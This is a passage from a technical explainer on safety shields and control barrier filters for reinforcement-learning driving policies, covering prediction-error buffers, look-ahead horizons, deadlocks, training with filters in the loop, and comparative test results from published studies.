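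The learned range can also be too narrow to cover a neighbor's first swerve, a weakness that doesn't show up in the averages. A neighbor that has driven gently for a minute has a narrow range, and the planner widens it only after the neighbor swerves. The safety proof assumes that no such surprise occurs within the planning horizon. Protecting against the first swerve requires starting from a wider range, which makes the car slower.

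### Model error and adaptive horizons

A prediction model that is slightly wrong at each step becomes more wrong with every step it predicts. Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*, add a buffer that grows accordingly. In the notation used here, their shield, called RAMPS, requires

h(x_j) ≥ (1 − γ)^j h(x_0) + E_j

for each predicted state j late enough for the control to affect it. (They write λ for 1 − γ, so a high λ is the cautious setting.) The model is linear, with x(next) = Ax + Bu + c, and each safety margin is linear too, with coefficients p. If no component of the state is off by more than ε after one step, the buffer is

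E_j = ε(‖pᵀ‖₁ + ‖pᵀA‖₁ + … + ‖pᵀA^(j−1)‖₁),

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. Each term is the most that one step's error can take from the margin by the time the prediction reaches state j.

In the braking model with distance as the margin, the buffer for the jth state is ε(j + 0.05j(j − 1)). If each step can add an error of 5 centimeters to the distance and 5 centimeters per second to the speed, the buffer is 0.05 meters for the first state, 0.30 for the fifth, 0.73 for the tenth and 1.95 for the twentieth. It grows faster than the number of steps because an error in speed keeps adding to the error in distance.

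A longer horizon therefore gives more warning but also demands more room. RAMPS handles this by trying several horizons in each cycle, up to a maximum of five steps, and using the longest one whose quadratic program has a solution. A binary search keeps the number of attempts low. If no horizon works, a backup policy takes over, which happened in under 2% of steps on simulated walking robots. (Moderate horizons also did best in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), where 25 steps gave more consistent results than 1, 10 or 50.)

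Shortening the horizon whenever the long one fails could be dangerous in a car. Suppose a car is 8 meters from an obstacle at 20 meters per second, with plain distance constraints and no buffer. The five-step program is infeasible because even full braking covers 9 meters. The four-step program has a solution and lets the car hold its speed for another step, since one step at full speed and three more under braking cover 7.7 meters. The shield would release the brakes after the longer check had shown that a crash was unavoidable. An adaptive horizon for driving should always be long enough to cover a full stop, or the shield should apply the backup maneuver when a longer check fails.

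When Ambadkar and colleagues removed the buffer, violations continued throughout training whatever the other settings were. But a λ that was too strict made the program infeasible more often and worsened both safety and reward. With a cruder model, which has a larger ε, the shield made bigger corrections and the policy earned less reward. It also had more violations in three of the five tasks.

Ambadkar and colleagues recommend setting ε to the 99th percentile of the one-step errors on recordings not used to fit the model. About 1 step in 100 then falls outside the bound, and their guarantee adds up these chances over every step. At ten steps per second, the guaranteed probability of staying safe falls to zero within 10 seconds. This setting may work well in practice, but a hard guarantee requires a bound that holds at every step.

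A buffer can vary over time. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) applies the filter to an ideal reference model while an adaptive controller makes the real system follow it. The constraints loosen as the difference between the real system and the model shrinks, so the buffer is large only while the system is adapting.

### A car that never goes

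A more cautious shield makes a car wait longer, and a small increase in caution can make the wait permanent. Suppose a turning car needs 1.8 seconds to clear the oncoming lane, where cars approach at 10 meters per second with 25 meters between them. At constant speed, the next car covers 18 meters in that time, so the turn is possible. If the shield must allow for the next car accelerating at 3 meters per second squared, that distance rises to 22.9 meters and the turn is still possible. At 5 meters per second squared, it rises to 26.1 meters, so no gap is long enough. When Rui Yang and colleagues simulated an intersection without signals, their worst-case planner waited for the whole junction to clear.

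A car can also get stuck without traffic. Suppose the goal is behind a stopped truck and the policy proposes driving straight at the truck's middle. The shield removes the forward motion, and if neither the proposal nor the constraint favors a side, the closest admissible control is to stand still. Nothing has changed by the next cycle, so the car stays there. Control engineers call this state an undesired equilibrium. Xue and Figueroa also describe a related failure near hollow shapes, such as the space between two vehicles parked at an angle, where a robot moves back and forth along the obstacle without escaping.

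Changing γ does not remove this deadlock. When the car is stopped beside a fixed obstacle, h stays constant. If h is above zero, the barrier condition holds strictly, so the shield leaves the policy's action unchanged and the car is stopped only because the policy proposed stopping. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) proves more generally that filters that minimally correct a proposed control can create undesired equilibria only on the boundary of the safe set, where h is zero. Changing γ affects how the car approaches the equilibrium but not where the equilibrium is.

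These filters can deadlock only on the boundary of the safe set. One published fix for deadlocks modifies the safety constraints, and according to *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024), it may let the system leave the safe set if the deadlock is on the boundary. Xue and Figueroa instead keep the safety constraint and add another that pushes the robot along the obstacle's edge. They prove that one version of this method removes undesired equilibria for obstacles of any shape. Their proof treats the robot as a point and leaves aside cases where the constraints conflict, so on a narrow road the car may still have to wait. A simpler option for a car is to give the policy a different path to follow, which changes its proposal.

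### Abrupt corrections

A shield that minimizes only the current correction may leave the car alone until the last moment and then brake hard. It may also switch on and off from one cycle to the next (chattering). The filter in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) reduces both problems by minimizing a weighted sum of the corrections over the next M steps. A larger M makes the filter intervene earlier, and M = 1 gives the ordinary filter. M is separate from the look-ahead horizon, which sets how many states must be safe. When M is greater than 1, the shield has to estimate what the policy will propose in later steps.

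Lawan, Carrasco and Su (2026), in *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)*, show that a system can become unstable when a filter switches on and off, even if it is stable with the filter always on and with it always off. For linear systems with one constraint of the kind they study, the barrier settings alone, not the weights in the quadratic program, determine how quickly the filtered system settles. An engineer who sees the car oscillate at the edge of the safe set should therefore adjust the barrier or the policy before the weights.

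Caution does not guarantee a smooth ride either. In the cut-in test, the worst-case planner's peak sideways jerk was more than twice that of the planner with a constant-speed forecast.

### An order for tuning

Several settings can hide each other's effects, so it helps to set the ones that have a right answer before adjusting the ones that depend on preference.

1. Fix the physical quantities: the braking the car can manage on the worst road it will use, the delay before a command takes effect, the length of the cycle and the required gaps. Build the stopping distance or a backup maneuver into the margin, so that γ doesn't have to make up for its absence.
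2. Tighten the vehicle shapes and improve the prediction model, then measure ε on fresh recordings. These steps enlarge the safe region without weakening the guarantee.
3. Decide which behavior by other drivers the shield must survive. This is a safety decision, so it should not depend on how long the car waits in a test. If the car then waits too long, try a backup maneuver that needs less room before narrowing the forecast.
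4. Set the horizon to cover the whole backup maneuver at the highest permitted speed. Extend it only if the growing buffers still leave admissible controls.
5. Start with γ at 1 and lower it until the braking is comfortable, watching for infeasible programs. Record it as a time gap so that it survives a change of cycle length.
6. Adjust the weights and M last, to smooth out whatever abruptness remains.

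The engineer should test each change on the same scenarios and measure the two kinds of conservativeness separately. To measure the size of the accepted region, the engineer can take a grid of starting states, find those from which some maneuver avoids contact, and count how many of those the shield accepts. To measure early intervention, the engineer can replay each corrected proposal without the correction, follow it with the backup maneuver, and count how often the car would have stayed safe. The log should also include the closest approach, the share of infeasible cycles, peak jerk, the number of usable gaps the car did not take, and any time the car stood still with zero margin while the policy was proposing to move.

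## Training the policy with the shield

Besides tuning the shield, an engineer can train a policy that needs less correction. The engineer can train the policy alone and add the shield at deployment, run the shield during training, or make its safety constraint part of the reward. In all three cases, the shield should stay on at deployment, because training alone does not make a policy provably safe.

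### What each option offers

The simplest approach is to add the shield only at deployment, as Guan and colleagues did with their left-turn system. Training then needs no solver, and the engineer can change the shield later without retraining. The policy also has to learn some caution, because it is penalized for collisions during training and has no shield to prevent them.

The drawback of a late shield is that it takes the car into states the policy hardly saw in training. If training episodes end when the car crashes, the policy gets little practice at standing a meter behind a stopped truck, since most cars that came so close were about to hit it. A shield routinely stops the car there, and the policy may then repeatedly output commands to accelerate. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes how such repeated attempts lead to chattering.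 In its tests with a small quadrotor drone, a policy trained without the safety filter followed a reference path poorly once the filter was on, while one trained with it flew more smoothly and accurately.

Running the shield during training removes this mismatch. It also prevents collisions while the policy learns, if every episode starts in a state from which the car can stay safe. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore draw a random starting state, run the filter's optimization on it, and draw again if the problem is infeasible.

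A shield in the training loop need not limit how good the policy can become. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training in the filtered environment and deploying with the same filter can produce an optimal safe policy. The proof shows that such a policy is attainable, but an algorithm may still take a long time to find it. A shield that rejects safe controls also rules out whatever those controls would have achieved. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a competitive touchdown game, uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns tactics that avoid needless overrides.

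Using the constraint only as a reward avoids running the solver and still teaches the policy to be cautious. But the policy learns by violating the constraint, so collisions occur during training.

### Why the learning signal disappears

A policy trained with a shield receives no penalty for proposing a dangerous control, because the reward and the next state depend only on the control the car executes.

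In the parked-van example, the constraint is −acceleration + 2·steering ≥ 1, and the shield projects the proposal (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). It projects (1.4, −0.8), which accelerates harder and steers the wrong way, to the same control. The car behaves identically and earns the same reward in both cases, so the training data don't show that (1, 0) is the less dangerous proposal. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. With one constraint, all the inadmissible proposals on a line perpendicular to the boundary project to the same control. At a corner where two constraints meet, a wedge of proposals projects to the same control.

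Random exploration helps only when the policy's proposal is near the boundary. Many algorithms add random variation to the policy's output to discover better controls. The proposal (1, 0) is 0.89 from the boundary, so if the variation has a standard deviation of 0.3 in each control, only about 1 in 700 sampled controls is admissible. If the proposal were 0.3 from the boundary, about 1 in 6 would be admissible.

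Aliasing may do little harm while the shield works, because the car executes a safe control anyway. It becomes dangerous when the policy has learned to rely on the shield for braking and the solver misses a deadline. In the benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues, a shield that replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones rarely intervened by the end of training, but the projecting shield kept intervening. One likely reason is that a random substitute usually earns less reward than a well-chosen safe action, so training favors actions that don't trigger the shield.

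### Which control to learn from

Each training step produces a record of the state x, a control, the reward r and the next state. A shield leaves two controls to choose from, the proposed u0 and the executed u:

(x, u0, r, x_next) or (x, u, r, x_next).

The executed control produced the reward, but recording it does not suit every algorithm. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common choice, is on-policy, meaning it learns from controls that the current policy has just drawn. It makes each control more or less likely according to how well it turned out. The update assumes that the recorded controls appear as often as the policy would draw them. Projection breaks this assumption because it moves unsafe controls onto the boundary of the safe set, so controls there are recorded more often than the policy would draw them.

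Off-policy algorithms can learn from controls the policy did not choose, including those chosen by a shield. But if the records contain only executed controls, the network that estimates future reward is not trained on unsafe ones, so its estimates for them are extrapolated.

The 2022 benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues compared four ways of recording controls for training on the pendulum and drone tasks, with five random seeds per configuration. The record contained either the proposed control, the proposed control with a penalty if the shield changed it, the executed control, or both the penalized proposal and the executed control. With PPO, learning from the executed control gave worse results and made training more sensitive to the algorithm's settings. It brought no improvement with off-policy algorithms. Recording only the proposed control was usually among the best options, and adding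 the penalty reduced interventions and improved overall performance for both replacement and projection.

These were small tasks, but current practice for driving is consistent with the result. Using a multi-vehicle version of PPO, Xu and colleagues execute the filtered control and record the proposed one.

### Charging for corrections

The penalty can grow with the size of the correction:

r′ = r − α(u0 − u)ᵀ(u0 − u),

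where α sets its weight. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with this squared form.

It restores the signal that projection removes. If the proposal misses a single constraint by D = b − aᵀu0, the squared correction is D²/(aᵀa). The slope of the penalty then pushes the proposal in the direction

2α(u − u0),

which points straight at the executed control. In the van example, the proposal (1, 0) costs 0.8α, and the push is α(−0.8, 1.6), toward less acceleration and more steering to the left. The worse proposal, (1.4, −0.8), costs 3.2α. A fixed charge for every correction would cost both the same and give the policy no direction to move in.

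In principle, the penalty does not lower the best achievable performance, because a policy could itself propose the controls the car executes behind the shield, drive the same way and incur no penalty. In practice, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn, α affects how the trained policy behaves, and the policy is not guaranteed to propose only safe controls.

Exploration is one reason α matters. If the policy aims exactly at the boundary and its proposals vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the shield corrects half of them and the average penalty is 0.045α. The policy can avoid this penalty by staying farther from the boundary than the shield requires. The policy also learns the shield's errors through the penalty. If the circles around the vehicles are too large, it learns to avoid gaps that the car could have used.

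Xu and colleagues charge for the absolute size of the correction instead of its square:

r′ = r − ζΔt(|change in acceleration|/v_max + |change in steering rate|/δ_max).

Here ζ is the weight, Δt is the cycle length, and v_max and δ_max are the highest speed and steering angle. With their settings, correcting the acceleration by 3 meters per second squared adds a penalty of about 0.06, and correcting the steering rate by 0.5 radians per second adds about 0.25. The push toward smaller corrections stays constant until the correction reaches zero, whereas the push from the squared penalty weakens as the proposal nears the boundary.

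### Passing gradients through the projection

An engineer can also treat the shield as the last layer of the policy network and differentiate through it. With one active constraint and equal weights, the slopes of the executed control with respect to the proposal form the matrix

P = I − aaᵀ/(aᵀa),

where I is the identity matrix. In the van example, the rows of P are (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2). During training, the slope of the expected reward passes through P before it reaches the policy. Suppose more acceleration would earn more reward and steering makes no difference, so the slope is (1, 0). P turns this into (0.8, 0.4), which means accelerating while steering left just enough to stay on the boundary. A policy that treats the shield as part of the environment has to discover this combination by trial.

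But P times a is zero, so training still doesn't push an unsafe proposal toward the boundary. At a corner of the admissible set, two constraints fix both of the car's controls, so every entry of P is zero and the policy learns nothing from that state.

The remedy is to add the term β(u0 − u)ᵀ(u0 − u), with β > 0, to the policy's training loss. This term has the same effect as the correction penalty, but its gradient comes directly from the projection, so no network has to learn it from experience.

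Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable performance is the same whether the shield is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when they differentiated through the shield, probably because P removes the signal exactly, while a value network only approximates the flat region and leaves some slope there. With suitable remedies, differentiating through the shield matched or outperformed the penalty method on a range of tasks.

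Differentiating through the shield takes more computation than penalizing its corrections, because every update requires the derivatives of the optimizer's solution. The penalty requires only the policy's proposed control and the shield's corrected one. It also works with any shield and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, so it seems the better starting point for a driving policy.

### The barrier condition as a reward

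Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, use a barrier condition in training without solving a quadratic program. They insert the policy's controls into the condition and call the result ψ, which is negative when the controls violate it. The safety reward for that condition is

−min(max(−ψ/ψ₀, 0), 1).

Each safety reward term is zero when its condition holds and falls in proportion to the violation, down to −1 when the violation reaches ψ₀. The total safety reward averages the terms for the left road edge, the right road edge and the other vehicles. The researchers leave out the solver because filtering becomes hard to scale when many vehicles constrain one another.

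The experiments simulated small connected vehicles, with a top speed of 1 meter per second, at a four-way intersection. The barrier reward was compared with rewards based on distance and on time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their velocity. Policies trained with the barrier reward had the highest score, calculated as successful exits minus collisions and a penalty for discomfort. The barrier reward was also less sensitive to its settings.

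In November 2026, Xu and colleagues replaced the one-step condition with their Backup-Horizon barrier function, which measures the room left if every vehicle brakes to a standstill. In the braking model, the reward then penalizes the car much earlier. Suppose a car holds 20 meters per second and γ, the share of the margin it may use up per step, is 0.2. A condition on plain distance doesn't penalize the car until the obstacle is 10 meters away, although the car needs 21 meters to stop. The Backup-Horizon condition penalizes it from 31 meters.

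They trained ten policies with each of three safety rewards, half on a map of a real roundabout and half on one of an intersection, and then tested them without any filter:

| Safety reward | Collisions per km, training map | Collisions per km, other map |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| One-step barrier | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Backup-Horizon barrier | 0.05 | 0.59 |

Throughput on the training map was nearly the same for all three rewards, so the safest policies were not simply slower at getting vehicles to their exits. The one-step barrier did worse here than in the May study, where it beat time to collision, but the May score also counted exits and comfort, and the vehicles and road layouts were different. On the unfamiliar map, there was still a collision every 1.7 kilometers even with the best reward, so a policy that has learned the constraint still needs a shield.

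### Results with the shield in the loop

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a filter could repair unsafe policies without letting them crash. They took ten policies from an early stage of training with the time-to-collision reward and fine-tuned each on both maps, which gave 20 runs per method. All the filtered runs included the correction penalty.

| Method during fine-tuning | Collisions per km during fine-tuning | Collisions per km afterward, without a filter |
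|---|---|---|
| No filter, time-to-collision reward | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| No filter, Backup-Horizon reward | 0.96 | about 0.04 |
| One-step barrier filter | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Fixed-horizon backup filter | 0 | 0.07 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0.04 |
| Backup-Horizon filter | 0 | 0.04 |

Before fine-tuning, the policies had 0.89 collisions per kilometer without a filter. Most of the improvement with the Backup-Horizon filter came in the first 40 of the 100 training iterations. Throughput rose from 0.86 to 1.02 vehicles per second, so the policies did not become safer by standing still. The share of controls the filter changed fell from 13.7% to 6.1%.

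Model predictive shielding, which switches to the backup maneuver instead of projecting, produced policies that were just as safe, so projection itself probably didn't cause the improvement. The experiment had no run with the filter but without the penalty, so it can't separate their effects. The results suggest using the Backup-Horizon reward in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, because it gives similar final safety without a solver in the loop. They also suggest that the filter is worth its extra computation when the policy has to adapt on real roads, though its guarantee there still depends on every vehicle cooperating.

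A shield with weaker guarantees can help too. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to drift a simulated car, sliding it through a bend with its rear tires at the limit of their grip. The policy proposes the path's curvature and estimates the road's friction, and a separate controller computes the steering and tire force. The shield checks ten predicted points and adjusts the curvature to keep the car within 1.5 meters of the path.

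Early in training, the filter made large corrections, but the car still drifted so far off the path that episodes ended early. The filter has no terminal safe set, and it predicts with a simplified model that holds the car's speed, slip angle and turning rate constant. The corrections shrank later in training as the policy's proposals improved. The complete system had a 26.0% lower average sideways error and a 41.7% lower average heading error than a policy that never had the filter. The system used the filter in both training and testing, so these figures combine what the policy learned with what the filter corrected during the test. Training took 19 hours and 15 minutes with the filter and 16 hours and 43 minutes without it, but training with the filter reached comparable performance in fewer episodes.

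Zhou and colleagues suggest removing the filter after enough training when computing time is short. This would be a mistake for a road car, because small corrections in training are no evidence that the car won't need a large one in a rare state.

### A critic that looks several steps ahead

The shields described so far need a prediction model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (October 2026), Ju, Peters and Arenz instead train a network, the safety critic, to estimate whether a robot will stay safe over the next H steps. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot, whose falls often come several steps after the stumble that caused them.

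The critic learns from recorded runs. Each step gets the label 1 if no failure follows within H steps, and 0 otherwise. Failures far in the future are harder to attribute to the present state, so an unsafe example loses 5% of its weight for each step before the failure. Other terms in the training objective limit how fast the score can drop between safe steps and keep it from jumping when the input changes slightly. As the policy improves, failures become rare and the critic could forget them, so Ju and colleagues store unsafe examples separately and fill 80% of each training batch with them.

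They train five critics and average the most pessimistic 40% of the scores, which means the lowest two. Linearizing the critic around the proposed control gives one constraint, aᵀu ≥ b, and the correction has a closed form:

u = u0 + a·max(0, b − aᵀu0)/(aᵀa + σ²/λ).

This is the usual one-constraint projection except for the last term, where σ measures how much the five critics disagree and λ is a penalty on slack. With their λ of 1,000 and a σ of 0.3, the term is only 0.00009, so it matters only when a is close to zero and the control hardly affects the predicted safety. An exact projection would then require a very large correction, and the slack keeps it smaller. The formula leaves out the control limits, so clipping the result can undo part of the correction.

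The filter runs during training, and an added loss penalizes the squared distance between the policy's average output and the filtered control. The robot trained on flat ground and then faced random pushes and corrupted commands on flat and uneven ground. It succeeded more often than a robot trained with ordinary PPO or one with a learned one-step barrier. The experiment does not separate the benefit of the longer prediction from the benefit of training with the filter.

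A test of four horizons isolates the effect of looking ahead. The robot acts 50 times per second, so the horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps covered 0.02, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 second. With one step, the critic missed failures that developed slowly, and the robot succeeded less often under strong disturbances. The 25-step critic caught more of them and gave the most consistent results. At 50 steps the shield intervened too much, which lowered the reward and sometimes the success rate as well. Longer horizons make the labels noisier and the critic more likely to overfit to the training conditions. (The published list of settings gives a horizon of 5 steps, which is not one of the four, so it is unclear which horizon the other experiments used.)

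The critic usually gave early warning of a fall, about 30 steps ahead on flat ground, compared with 12 for a predictor modeled on an earlier method called SafeFall. But both classified only about 60% of episodes correctly when Ju and colleagues judged them on the last five steps of each episode. A critic with that error rate can help train a policy, but it can't replace a verified check in a car.

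The half-second horizon does not carry over to driving either. Labels that cover only half a second would have the same flaw as short horizons in the braking model, where a car at 20 meters per second needs a horizon of 2.1 seconds. But labels that cover that much time would depend on what other drivers happened to do in the recorded runs. An engineer could reduce this noise by simulating the backup maneuver from each recorded state and labeling the state by whether the maneuver succeeds.

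## Testing a shield and reading the evidence

To measure what a shield contributes, an engineer has to run the same policy in the same traffic with and without it. Finding out how far ahead the shield should look requires a second comparison, in which only the look-ahead horizon changes. Published driving studies often make only the first comparison, or neither, so each study's setup matters as much as its collision count.

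### A test plan

The test needs at least these versions of the system:

- the policy with no shield;
- a one-step check on plain distance;
- n-step checks with several values of n, such as 5, 10 and 19 (the last covers a full stop from 10 meters per second with brakes of 6 meters per second squared);
- a shield with a verified backup maneuver, once with projection and once with a direct switch to the maneuver.

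Everything except the horizon stays the same: the policy, the starting states, the random seeds, the safety margins, the forecasts for other vehicles, the solver and the response when the program is infeasible. If the one-step version responds to infeasibility by braking fully and the 19-step version continues a stored plan, the test compares two fallbacks as well as two horizons.

Each version also needs its own tuning, on scenarios outside the test. Xu and colleagues tuned the decay rate and other settings of every filter they compared. Among the settings nearly as safe as the safest, they chose the one that got the most vehicles to their exits.

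A shield is worth testing with both the finished policy and a half-trained one. The finished policy shows the performance to expect in use, but it may seldom propose anything dangerous, so it hardly tests the shield. The half-trained policy tests the shield much harder.

Running every version on the same scenarios makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a 5-step and a 19-step shield give the same result in all but six scenarios, and only the 5-step shield collides in those six. If the two were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that collides in each of the six, and the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. If the 5-step shield collides in 0.5% of scenarios and the 19-step shield never does, it would take about 1,200 scenarios on average to see six such cases.

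### What to measure

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Per run and per kilometer, with separate counts for vehicles and road edges |
| Share of steps corrected | Steps in which the applied control differs from the proposal, divided by all steps |
| Size of correction | Average and largest change in steering and acceleration, each divided by its range |
| Steps with no admissible control | Counted before any slack or fallback takes effect |
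| Fallback stops | How often the backup maneuver takes over, and how often it ends in a standstill |
| Travel time | Over all runs, including those in which the car never arrives |
| Worst-case computing time | Longest cycle and number of missed deadlines, on the car's own computer |

Two shields can intervene equally often but correct the policy's actions by different amounts. Kochdumper and colleagues tested their shield and an earlier one on a simulated drone flying through 100 tunnels full of obstacles. Both shields intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 steps, but the average correction was 1.13 meters per second with their shield and 1.22 with the earlier one.

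Average travel time can mislead when some runs never finish. An average over only the completed runs favors a shield that leaves the car stuck in the hardest scenarios, because those runs are left out. Counting each unfinished run as taking the full time limit avoids this.

The engineer has to time the whole cycle, not only the solver. In the Backup-Horizon filter of Xu and colleagues, solving the quadratic programs took at most 0.2 milliseconds, while the average step took between 3.3 and 8.0 milliseconds, depending on the number of vehicles. Most of that time went into predicting the backup maneuver, building the constraints and checking the answer. In dense traffic, the 95th percentile was between 12 and 13.8 milliseconds. That is far below the 100 milliseconds available, but the 95th percentile is a poor guide to the worst case, because at ten cycles per second a slower cycle occurs every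 two seconds on average.

The test should also delay the solver on purpose to see what the car does. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest reserving a fixed computing time, predicting every state the car could reach in that time, and starting the safety check from those states.

### Whole systems at an intersection

In 100 simulated runs, Guan and colleagues compared their intersection system, which includes the five-step shield, with two others. One was a rule-based planner that searched for a collision-free path and followed it with a conventional controller. The other was a policy trained by ordinary model-free reinforcement learning, which doesn't use a prediction model.

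| | System with shield | Rule-based planner | Model-free policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Red lights run | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Decisions that took over 1 second | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Average time to cross | 7.9 s | 24.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Computing time per step (upper quantile) | 5.8 ms | 74.0 ms | 4.9 ms |

The shielded system's advantage over the rule-based planner was speed, since neither had any collisions. It crossed in a third of the planner's time and was nearly as fast as the model-free policy, which crashed in almost a third of its runs.

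These figures can't show what the five-step check contributed, because the two learned systems also differed in their training. Guan and colleagues never removed the shield or changed its horizon, and none of their measures counts its corrections. The policy might have avoided most or all collisions without the shield. Repeating the 100 runs with horizons of 0, 1, 5 and 25 states would show how much the check contributed, with little extra work.

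They also drove a real car through a real intersection nine times, turning left, going straight and turning right three times each. For legal reasons, the traffic and signals existed only in a simulator. The car's satellite positioning placed it among the simulated vehicles, and the system steered around them. All nine runs ended without a collision or a traffic violation, and every step took less than 15 milliseconds on the car's computer. The runs tested the system on real steering, brakes and tires, but not the car's ability to detect other road users, because the simulator supplied their positions.

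### The same agent with and without a shield

Kochdumper and colleagues directly compared the same agent with and without a shield in 2,000 traffic scenarios from a public collection. The agent had been trained without the shield. The shield prevented all 10 collisions that occurred without it and raised the share of scenarios in which the car reached its goal from 95.35% to 96.25%.

The reduction in collisions is hard to attribute to chance. Ten scenarios had a collision in only one version, and in all ten it was the version without the shield. If the shield made no difference, the chance of a result this one-sided would be about 0.2%.

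The gain in goals reached is less certain. Of the 18 additional successes, at most 10 can be former collisions, so at least 8 must have failed in some other way before. The published results give only totals, not how many scenarios changed in each direction. If 18 scenarios went from failure to success and none went the other way, the improvement is clear, but if 100 improved and 82 got worse, chance could explain the difference. In either case, this test shows no sign that the shield made the agent worse at reaching its goal. Wang reports a similar result for highway driving, where an agent with a barrier-function shield reached its goal as often as one without.

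A shield can prevent a crash without blocking the maneuver, as one of the 2,000 scenarios shows. The unshielded agent changed lanes too early and hit a truck in the next lane. The shielded agent changed lanes a little later and reached its goal.

In replayed traffic, the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. A recorded driver doesn't slow down when the car pulls in ahead or swerve in surprise when it brakes, so the test can count collisions that a real driver would have prevented and miss others that a real driver would have caused. Kochdumper and colleagues also tested only one horizon, 0.8 seconds, so their result supports having a shield but doesn't help in choosing its horizon.

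### One step against a full stop

Xu and colleagues come closest to the test plan. They ran the ten half-trained policies from their fine-tuning experiment on both maps, with 16 vehicles on the roundabout and 12 at the intersection. Using three random seeds per map, they tested each filter in 60 runs of one simulated minute each. All the filters corrected the same policies and used the same solver.

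| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks per 1,000 vehicle-steps | Arrivals per second | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 | – |
| One-step, exact shapes | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 | 8.0 ms |
| Best one-step filter | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.12 | 15.8 ms |
| Fixed-horizon backup | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 | 15.5 ms |
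| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 | 12.3 ms |
| Backup-Horizon, rounded shapes | 0 | 0 of 60 | 6.9 | 1.20 | 9.0 ms |
| Backup-Horizon, exact shapes | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 | 12.6 ms |

A run "lost the guarantee" if it ever reached a state from which the backup maneuver would have violated a safety margin.

The second and last rows differ only in whether the filter's condition applies to plain distance or to the room left after a full stop. That change alone took collisions from 0.61 per kilometer to none. Rounding off the vehicles' shapes caused no collisions as long as the filter looked ahead to a standstill, so the short look-ahead was to blame, not crude geometry. Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step in which the quadratic program was infeasible. (There were five such filters, with between 0.25 and 1.22 collisions per kilometer.)

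None of the backup-based filters had a collision, so only the other measures can rank them. The fixed-horizon filter lost its guarantee in 14 runs. In the worst state among the filters that lost the guarantee without colliding, braking would have left a clearance 1.21 meters too small. Model predictive shielding kept the guarantee but switched to full braking 20 times as often as the Backup-Horizon filter. The extra braking hardly affected arrivals, but passengers would probably notice it.

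A version of the Backup-Horizon filter that solves one joint problem for all vehicles was no safer and took 80.6 milliseconds per step. With 20 or more vehicles, it exceeded the 100-millisecond cycle. Varying the decay rate γ between 0.1 and 1 caused no collisions, and only the most cautious setting, 0.1, noticeably reduced arrivals, to 1.02 per second.

In the table, a collision between two vehicles counts twice, and touching the edge of the lane also counts as a collision. Most of the one-step filters' collisions were of this second kind. A vehicle that collides starts again on a new route, so a filter that prevents collisions raises the number of arrivals even if no vehicle drives faster.

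The experiment tests the shortest and longest horizons: looking one step ahead, and looking far enough ahead for the car to come to a full stop. It does not test horizons of five or ten states, so it does not show how quickly collisions would fall as the horizon grows.

Earlier studies outside driving compared neighboring horizons, with mixed results. Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024), in *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, shielded a simulated satellite that had to photograph targets without draining its battery or overspeeding the wheels that turn it. One of their policies broke these rules in 11.7% of 1,000 simulations without a shield, 0.6% with a one-step shield and 0.9% with a two-step shield. The difference between 6 and 9 failures could easily be due to chance. Reed and colleagues suspect the shields made nearly the same decisions because the safety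 model was so pessimistic. Each step lasted three minutes, so even the one-step shield looked far ahead.

Looking further ahead did help in a Pacman-like game tested by Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*. Their shield makes risky moves less likely instead of forbidding them. The normalized count of violations during training fell from 0.82 with one step to 0.65 with two and 0.57 with three, while the time to evaluate the shield rose from 0.01 to 0.08 to 0.66 seconds. Looking four steps ahead took 27 seconds, and they report no safety result for that horizon. The longer horizons also used more sensors (24 for three steps, compared with 4 for one), so some of the improvement may come from detecting ghosts farther away.

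### Replacing the drivers at a roundabout

In their last test, Xu and colleagues used drone recordings of a German roundabout. They selected 112 periods with only cars and vans on the road, which contained 1,264 vehicles driving 115 kilometers in total. They replaced every human-driven vehicle with a simulated one that entered at the same time, position and speed and followed the same route. Policies fine-tuned with the Backup-Horizon filter drove the simulated vehicles, with the filter on.

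| | Human drivers | Filtered policies |
|---|---|---|
| Median travel time | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Vehicles that stopped before entering | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Median jerk (root mean square) | 0.94 m/s³ | 3.66 m/s³ |

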